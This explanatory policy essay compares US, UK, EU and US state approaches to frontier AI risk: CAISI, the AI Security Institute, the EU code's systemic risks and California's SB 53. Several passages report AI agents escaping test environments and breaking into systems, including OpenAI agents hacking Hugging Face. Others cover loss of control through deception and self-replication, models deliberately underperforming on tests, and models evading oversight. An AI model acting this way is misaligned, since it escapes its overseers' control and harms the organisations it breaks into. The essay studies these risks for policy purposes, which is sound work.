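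The White House justified the change as a defence of free speech, and argued that AI bought by the government should reflect objective truth. The same plan still addressed some societal harms. It called for the Department of Labor to set up a research hub on AI and jobs, and proposed that NIST develop a benchmark for detecting deepfakes in court evidence, but neither measure required anything of AI developers.

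By then the Commerce Department had also changed the role of the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tests advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" under voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick also asked it to examine foreign rivals' models for backdoors and malign influence, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

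The strength of the evidence can't fully explain why the government chose these risks, although the word "demonstrable" suggests that it chose those with the strongest evidence. Researchers had been documenting biased output from language models for years, whereas the evidence that models could help someone make a biological weapon was newer and more disputed. National security agencies deal with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which may also help explain the choice.

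The institute's tests changed little when it was renamed. In late 2024, before the renaming, it and its British counterpart tested an Anthropic model's biological knowledge, hacking and software development abilities, and the strength of its safeguards, but did not test for bias. NIST had addressed bias mainly in its guidance, so the Action Plan's instruction on the framework probably mattered more for societal harms than the renaming did.

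Although the White House wanted misinformation removed from the general framework, CAISI still tested for one form of it. In a September 2025 evaluation, it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Misleading political content therefore remained a concern where a foreign government might be behind it.

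The change of priorities also affected outside researchers. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the agreement setting out what it expected of the institute's research partners. One researcher warned him that the change could leave systems that discriminate by income or other characteristics unchecked.

### The UK institute drops "safety"

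The UK also started from a broad list. *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which the UK government wrote for the first AI Safety Summit, covers misuse, loss of control and societal harms. The government then set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate capabilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, the government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, which would include discrimination by a hiring tool.

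Some members of Parliament already thought the government's approach was too narrow. In early 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for more attention to near-term security and societal risks and to commercial opportunities, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee feared that the UK would otherwise come to depend on overseas companies. It also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules that govern them.

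A year later, the UK government moved towards security and commercial opportunity and away from some societal risks. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement explicitly ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a way to encourage economic growth while protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them, and said the institute's work would stay the same.

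Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. If the security institute doesn't check frontier models for bias before their release, probably no other public body will. It could reasonably leave discrimination to equality and data-protection regulators, which already enforce laws on it, but they mostly deal with organisations that use AI systems and don't normally test frontier models at that stage.

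Kyle's claim of continuity was partly right. The institute's May 2025 research agenda includes human influence and societal resilience alongside weapons-related science, hacking, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots as well as biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and loss of control. The institute's remit is therefore wider than its name suggests, and wider than CAISI's. It clearly includes the invoice fraud, while the three risks Lutnick named cover the fraud only if it involves hacking.

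### Hacking becomes the first test

The US government returned to frontier models in June 2026 with an executive order on AI and security. The order asked companies to let the government assess frontier models for up to 30 days before release. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) treated this request as a sharp change of direction. The scheme is voluntary and focuses on hacking. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists it alongside measures on cybersecurity and the prosecution of cybercrime.

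Mingyan Liu describes the scheme in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and participating developers are asked to give the government early access to it. "Trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive the model next so that they can use it before wider release.

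Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, nobody outside the agency has the authority to catch the error. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. These centres depend on government sponsors rather than AI developers, and they already have secure facilities and experienced staff. An extra assessor would require more time and money, though Liu considers this manageable. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

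The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported that the White House did not publish the framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn what to try. The case for hiding the general criteria is weaker, because without them outsiders can't tell how much hacking ability the government considers dangerous, or whether it applies the same standard to every company.

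### What CAISI works on now

CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The reason is presumably an order Trump signed in September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the institute's documents, "SI" includes the systems that other bodies call AI and does not imply that a system surpasses humans.

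The institute's recent publications concern chemistry, models' help with dangerous tasks, and AI agents that escape control. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark made through a partnership with CAISSI. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a call for comments on draft guidance, open until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much a model's help improves what people can do. A study might, for instance, give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine. The difference in how far the two groups get with a laboratory task is one component of marginal risk.

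Loss of control was absent from both the 2024 profile and Lutnick's three examples, but the government now has guidance on a form of it. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test AI agents. The practices cover the whole course of an incident, from preparing staff and monitoring agents to shutting down unwanted activity, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

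The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. If a company asks an agent to test a copy of its payment system, and the agent breaks out and changes the real one, that would be a control incident even if staff noticed within a minute. It would not count if a criminal had tricked the agent into doing it, because an adversary would have given the instruction. A hiring agent that follows its instructions and rejects qualified women wouldn't count either. Loss of control defined this way is much easier to observe and report than a permanent takeover, but the definition provides little information about the worst case.

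The institute's independence is also in doubt. It belongs to the Commerce Department, but White House officials recently asked its staff to report informally to one of their offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Such an arrangement could influence which risks the institute studies without any public change to its remit.

### Proposals in Congress

Some legislators want a list with more legal force. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed six principles for governing catastrophic risks and other AI harms, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

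Three more detailed proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", an article that *Transformer* published in December 2026. None has become law, and they differ in what else they would do:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would add no binding federal safety standards to these shared powers.
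- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The power to block a release is more useful against some risks than others. A regulator can test whether a model helps people build weapons and block its release if it does. Job losses depend on what thousands of employers do after release, so testing a model beforehand can reveal much less about them.

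*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal hosted on the Washington Sun's website, goes further in setting priorities by proposing a scale of hazard levels that covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the scale, with required safeguards for each level, and would check it against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners do at large banks, with full access to the companies' models and facilities. They would not oversee content moderation or business decisions.

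The proposal also covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. These systems would need a documented risk assessment and independent tests before deployment, and contractors would have to tell the government about known risks and serious incidents. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented their systems could be liable for the resulting harm.

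The proposed scale is based on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear comparison is only partly helpful, because inspectors can calculate a facility's hazard from the type and amount of radioactive material on site. A model's dangerous abilities can only be estimated through tests, and they may change when someone gives the model new tools or a better prompt. A common scale would still spare developers from each inventing their own and let the public compare companies, but it would have no level for discrimination, however severe.

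### Two parliamentary committees

In the UK, two committees of Parliament have criticised the government's approach on different grounds. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights accepts that ministers have taken important steps on national security, but is concerned about equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. It heard about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and scan people's faces in public without their consent.

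Some such uses may already be illegal. But the committee found that no single body coordinates the many regulators, so some victims cannot get redress. It also objected that large developers can pass liability to the smaller organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations are often less able to find or prevent the fault. The committee wants whoever is best placed to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, which would shift more responsibility back to developers. The AI Security Institute tests developers' models but does not focus on bias.

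*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, followed on 18 November and is mainly about frontier models. The committee argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments and reached government systems have damaged that trust. It uses the government's aim of economic growth to argue for stronger rules.

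The report identifies ten gaps in UK policy. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk. The committee wants ministers, accountable to Parliament, to make these decisions with advice from researchers and industry. The AI Security Institute currently depends on companies' cooperation and has no regulatory powers. If it judged that a model gave novices too much help with a pathogen, it could not stop the developer from releasing the model.

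Several other gaps are hard to close without settling the first. The committee found no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt deployment. A duty to report requires a definition of reportable harm, and a power to halt a model requires a standard for using it. The committee also found too few safeguards for "irreversible release", a particular problem for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them.

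The committee recommends combining five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. Digital rights have their own chapter of about two pages, separate from the ten gaps, which take up about fourteen. The framework would give people protections and remedies, close to what the human rights committee wants for people harmed by AI systems.

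The proposed duty to prevent harm could help them more, since it would apply before anyone was hurt. How much more depends on the definition of harm, which is still missing. If ministers define harm as death, injury and major economic damage, the duty will apply mainly to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If they include discrimination and loss of privacy, developers will have to look for both before release, and the government will need a body that can check the results.

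## The European Union's four specified systemic risks

The European Union already imposes a duty like the one the British committee wants. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of those models. The AI Act defines these risks broadly enough to include threats to fundamental rights. But most companies comply by following a code of practice, which names only four risks that they must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Early drafts of the code also required them to assess discrimination.

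### From the definition to the code

In the AI Act, a systemic risk has three essential features. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact can spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the firms that build products on a model and those firms' customers.

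"Systemic risk" means something different in EU law than in the *International AI Safety Report*. For example, helping a terrorist make a pathogen is a systemic risk in EU law, but the report would class it as malicious use.

Officials can't test every model for high-impact capabilities, so the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) has systemic risk unless its provider successfully contests this. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the final text. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than computing power, and give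 providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Training computation is fairly easy to check, but a model that passed the threshold in 2023 is now well behind the most advanced models.

Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models. Article 55 of the Act then requires them to assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes in detail how to do so. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the code, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is the last part of the code and contains the rules on systemic risk.

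The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, and according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the code also informs how the Commission assesses those means. The four risks therefore probably matter even to companies that reject the code.

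### What Appendix 1 contains

Appendix 1 of the chapter starts from the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, environmental damage, loss of privacy, discrimination, threats to democratic processes and economic security, and harm to non-human welfare. Some of its examples, such as concentration of power, are not among the twelve risks in NIST's profile.

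The appendix then lists possible sources of these harms, in three groups:

| Source | What it means | Number listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What a model can do | 14 | Hacking, evading human oversight, automating AI research |
| Propensities | How a model tends to behave | 10 | Discriminatory bias, making things up, resisting changes to its goals |
| Affordances and context | How and where people can use it | 13 | Access to tools, number of users, safeguards that are easy to remove |

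Unlike many published lists, this one mostly separates harms from their sources. For example, discriminatory bias is a source, and the resulting discrimination is a harm. One exception is the entry among the 14 capabilities for any that "could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which describes a harm rather than something the model can do.

Only one of the four "specified systemic risks", harmful manipulation, usually counts as a societal harm. It is roughly the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The chapter defines the other three as follows.

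**CBRN** covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A model can contribute by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they could do. The definition therefore covers helping a novice make a weapon they otherwise couldn't, as well as helping an expert make a worse one. It applies at every stage, from design and acquisition to release and use.

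**Loss of control** covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model creating or improving other AI systems on its own. The category is broader than the "control incident" in the US guidance, because a European provider has to consider how people could lose control even if no incident has occurred.

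**Cyber offence** covers the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, the model may lower the barriers to entry or increase the impact, for instance by finding software flaws automatically or helping an attacker hit many targets at once. The invoice fraud from the first section would not normally qualify.

The words "significantly lowering" and "significantly increasing" make CBRN and cyber offence partly questions of marginal risk, but the chapter doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as significant.

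### How a provider identifies other risks

Suppose a company is about to release a model that recruitment agencies will use to screen job applicants. The company must assess the four specified risks in any case. For discrimination, it must first work out whether the risk is systemic.

The company first lists candidate risks. It must draw on the examples in the appendix, which include discrimination. It must also take account of research, past incidents, near misses, and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then checks each candidate against the three essential features in the Act's definition. It also considers six other characteristics: whether the risk grows with the model's capability, grows with the model's reach, develops quickly, can trigger other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to cause disproportionate harm.

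A biased screening model could have a large impact, and the bias could spread to every agency that used it. The risk is much less clearly specific to the most advanced models, since older and simpler hiring software was also biased. The company could reasonably leave discrimination out of the rest of the process for that reason. A critic could reply that only a very capable model can interview applicants and reject them without a recruiter, so the bias now affects decisions that older software never made. The chapter leaves the decision to the company, which must keep a record of its key decisions in case the AI Office requests it.

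Catastrophic risks are also more likely to fit the six further characteristics. An engineered pandemic would fit at least five of them. Biased hiring clearly fits only one, which is that the risk grows with the model's reach. Among the societal harms, concentration of power probably has a better chance of qualifying, because a company with a far more capable model could gain an advantage that no one could get from older software.

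Samwald and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. This helps justify keeping loss of control on the list, although it has no historical record. The principle gives less support for including discrimination, because there is plenty of evidence of harm and the dispute is about whether advanced models are specifically responsible.

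### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Once the company identifies a systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm in words or numbers.

Testers must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to bring out the model's abilities. They should also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The chapter describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than an earlier model that already counts as safe, or the company searched early but found no qualified evaluators.

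The company then compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four specified risks, it must define "systemic risk tiers", measurable levels based mainly on capability, similar to the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. For biological weapons, a company might define one tier for models that save trained biologists time, a second for models that let a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and a third for models that help experts design a new one. If its latest model could already help design a new pathogen, the company would need to add a higher tier.

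If tiers don't suit another systemic risk, a company can use different criteria for it. That makes sense for discrimination, because a more capable model isn't necessarily more biased. A company could instead set a limit on how much rejection rates may differ between equally qualified men and women.

The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after release, or users get around the safeguards. It then has to judge each risk and the model's overall systemic risk. The chapter gives no formula for combining, say, a small chance of a pandemic with a larger chance of election manipulation.

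If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It may also have to restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market. These obligations are stronger than anything in NIST's profile, but the company chooses the tiers itself and explains why they are adequate.

According to GovAI, companies assess biological risk with different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. They have focused on ordinary public releases and paid less consistent attention to programmes that give selected users special access. The AI Office also has little information about how companies monitor and respond to new findings. If two companies had equally dangerous models, one could therefore judge its model acceptable while the other held its model back, and the AI Office might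 struggle to tell which was right.

Discrimination can still reach the AI Office after release. Signatories must report serious incidents involving their models within deadlines that depend on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

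A company that had decided discrimination was not a systemic risk might therefore still have to report a serious case of it.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The code went through three drafts before the final version. Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives six risks in the draft of November 2024, and MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* gives five in its successor:

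| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, as loss of human oversight | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Not listed separately | Included under loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | Only an example of a risk to consider |

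Automated AI research and discrimination are no longer separate specified risks, but both are still in the final text. Automated AI research comes under loss of control, so providers have to assess at least the part of it that relates to that risk. Discrimination moved to the examples after the second draft, and a provider can now rule it out. The definition of harmful manipulation also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, but only when someone is using a model to influence people, so it would not cover a biased hiring tool.

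Several principles adopted by the chairs of the drafting groups help explain the shorter list. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for stricter measures against "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm". The Act also required the chairs to take international approaches into account. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs described a link to frontier capabilities as the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and urged the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks with that link.

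International approaches do not clearly support leaving discrimination out of the four specified risks. Recital 110 of the Act, which the appendix cites, includes harmful bias and discrimination among the risks those approaches had identified, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. A narrow list had more support by mid-2025, since the British and American testing institutes had both turned towards security.

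The argument about frontier capabilities is stronger, but the drafters applied it unevenly in the final text. Hacking and propaganda existed long before advanced AI, so the drafters focused on how much a model adds to them, such as by lowering barriers to attack. They could have defined discrimination similarly, for instance as bias in decisions that only advanced models can make without human help. That would have left most bias in existing software to other laws while still requiring providers to look for new forms.

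Some civil society groups wanted a broader category. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected to both "large-scale" and "illegal" in its comments on the first draft. It feared that a requirement of scale would lead providers to neglect small minorities, the people whom anti-discrimination law most needs to protect. It added that courts and regulators had not yet established how that law applies to general-purpose models, so providers could not easily tell what was illegal. The final text is broader because it uses neither qualifier, but the obligation is weaker because non-discrimination appears only as an example.

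The drafters, Samwald and colleagues, partly answer such objections by noting that the chapter covers models, not the AI systems built on them, and that other EU laws complement it. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including hiring software. An employer's choice of data and settings can matter as much as the underlying model, so it is reasonable to regulate the hiring tool directly. The weakness is that a developer could reduce a shared bias once, in the model, whereas thousands of employers would each have to find it.

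Industry also objected, mostly to the amount of regulation. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The chairs tried to limit the burden by aiming the safety rules at a handful of providers and letting smaller companies report in less detail. Meta must still meet the Act's obligations for any model they cover.

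The compulsory list could change again. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would come in mid-2027.

### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it objected to the rules on copyright or transparency. Neither Meta nor the Chinese developer DeepSeek was on the list. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of its reach.

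A company that opts out of a chapter can't use that chapter to demonstrate compliance, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. xAI must therefore show compliance on copyright and transparency in some other way.

Providers had a year to prepare before the European Commission could enforce their obligations. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers when discussions aren't enough.

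The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the new powers, gives five examples of systemic risk: the code's four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights". An announcement can't add to the code's compulsory list, but this one suggests that the Commission still sees fundamental rights as part of the legal duty.

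The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

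Loss of control soon needed more attention because rogue OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had also reported incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026), the Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

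The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, helped write the questions about these incidents. In November it discussed the scope of its first projects, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The last of these could include discrimination, but the panel has no separate project on fundamental rights.

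The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain used the incidents to argue for tougher enforcement. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they say the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if requests for information fail. That would require more staff. The chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Pour Demain later found projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

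### What the simplification package changed

The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission. The requirement for certain users to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before deploying it also starts only in December 2027. The package did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

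The delay weakens the case for leaving discrimination to the rules on high-risk systems. Providers have had to assess the four specified risks since August 2025. The Act's main safeguards against a biased hiring tool will take effect more than two years later, although existing anti-discrimination and data-protection laws apply in the meantime.

The package also strengthened protection against one kind of societal harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. The code mentions such material only as an example of a risk to consider. The EU can evidently impose firm rules on a societal harm when the prohibited output is easy to describe. A ban on discriminatory decisions would be harder to apply, because bias can often be seen only by comparing thousands of cases.

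### Forecasting the next level of risk

For each risk with tiers, the code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. Companies have to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, so they should also revisit these estimates regularly.

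Companies can draw on surveys and forecasts they produce together. Their shared taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, would be an obvious place to organise this work. With a joint forecast, companies could warn governments of a coming danger without revealing any one company's plans. Forecasting together might also correct for a company's incentive to predict slow progress, since people would ask whether its safeguards were ready if it predicted imminent danger.

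At its meeting on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed how evidence from the real-world use of models could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. It also examined clauses that let a company reconsider its safety approach if competitors release more capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Otherwise, one company's unsafe release could lead all the others to lower their standards.

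The forecasts will always include the four specified risks, because those must have tiers. Even a company that identifies discrimination as a systemic risk can use criteria other than tiers for it, and then it doesn't have to forecast how that risk will develop.

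## California's legal definition of catastrophic risk and the laws in New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the amount of damage in a single incident, whereas the EU's code requires companies to reason about whether a risk is systemic. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition almost word for word.

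### What counts as catastrophic

The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Intangible property counts, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

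- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The three routes resemble three of the EU's four specified risks. The fourth, harmful manipulation, has no equivalent in California's definition. California's route for cyberattacks is also narrower than the EU's. A European provider has to consider criminals who use a model to attack a power grid, but California's definition excludes the same attack if the criminals supervise the model closely.

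Theft includes "theft by false pretense", so the invoice fraud from the first section could qualify if an AI agent ran it alone and took more than $1 billion. At $50,000 per victim, that would require more than 20,000 victims. The act doesn't define "single incident", so it is unclear whether 20,000 fraudulent emails would count as one incident or 20,000.

Some sudden disasters probably don't qualify. Suppose a model in hospital software miscalculates doses and 60 patients die in one night. The death toll is high enough, but the model didn't help with a weapon, do anything like the listed crimes or evade anyone's control.

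The act also excludes risks from three sources. The first is lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military use regardless of the number of deaths. The second is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is information already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

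The exclusion for public information tests marginal risk against a fairly stable baseline. A developer can't defend a new model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives the same instructions, which partly avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with every release.

The definition is much less precise about probability than about severity. A developer has to decide for itself whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic is "material".

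### Ten expected deaths a year, two legal results

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the single-incident requirement does. One model gives terrorists a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. Another model gives dangerous medical advice, and each of its 10 million users has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of dying as a result. Both risks come to 10 expected deaths a year:

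- Pathogen: 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 10
- Medical advice: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

Over ten years, the pathogen has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody, while the medical advice kills about 100 people. Yet only the pathogen can meet the threshold. The deaths from medical advice happen one at a time, in different homes, so no single incident comes close to 50, even though the total would pass 50 after about five years. Dropping the single-incident requirement would not bring these deaths under the act, because bad medical advice is not one of the three routes.

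There are good reasons to treat the two risks differently. A pandemic could overwhelm hospitals, and nobody could learn from the first case in time to prevent the rest. The developer of the medical chatbot could correct it after the first few deaths, but only if somebody noticed that the deaths had a common cause, and SB 53 doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

The threshold has the advantage of clarity. After an event, officials can count the dead and injured without deciding how much discrimination or lost privacy is as bad as a death. Developers know beforehand how severe a scenario must be to belong in their safety frameworks, though they still have to guess how likely it is.

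SB 53 leaves smaller and more gradual harms to other laws, which it explicitly keeps in force. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists separate state laws on children and companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers.

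According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and New York's law is unusual because it targets catastrophic harm. Societal harms such as bias and deception fall under different statutes from catastrophic harm partly because legislators wrote separate laws for different companies. For example, a law on companion chatbots covers one kind of product, while SB 53 applies to whoever trains the most advanced models.

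### Who is covered and what they must publish

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering basics such as intended uses and restrictions. It must also report serious incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. Large developers must add the results of their risk assessments to the transparency report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They also have to publish a frontier safety framework that describes how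 they approach:

- capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow from them
- the review of assessments and safeguards before a release or extensive internal use
- assessment by third parties
- national, international and industry standards
- the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model)
- critical safety incidents
- risks from using models inside the company, including models that get around oversight
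- internal governance and updates to the framework

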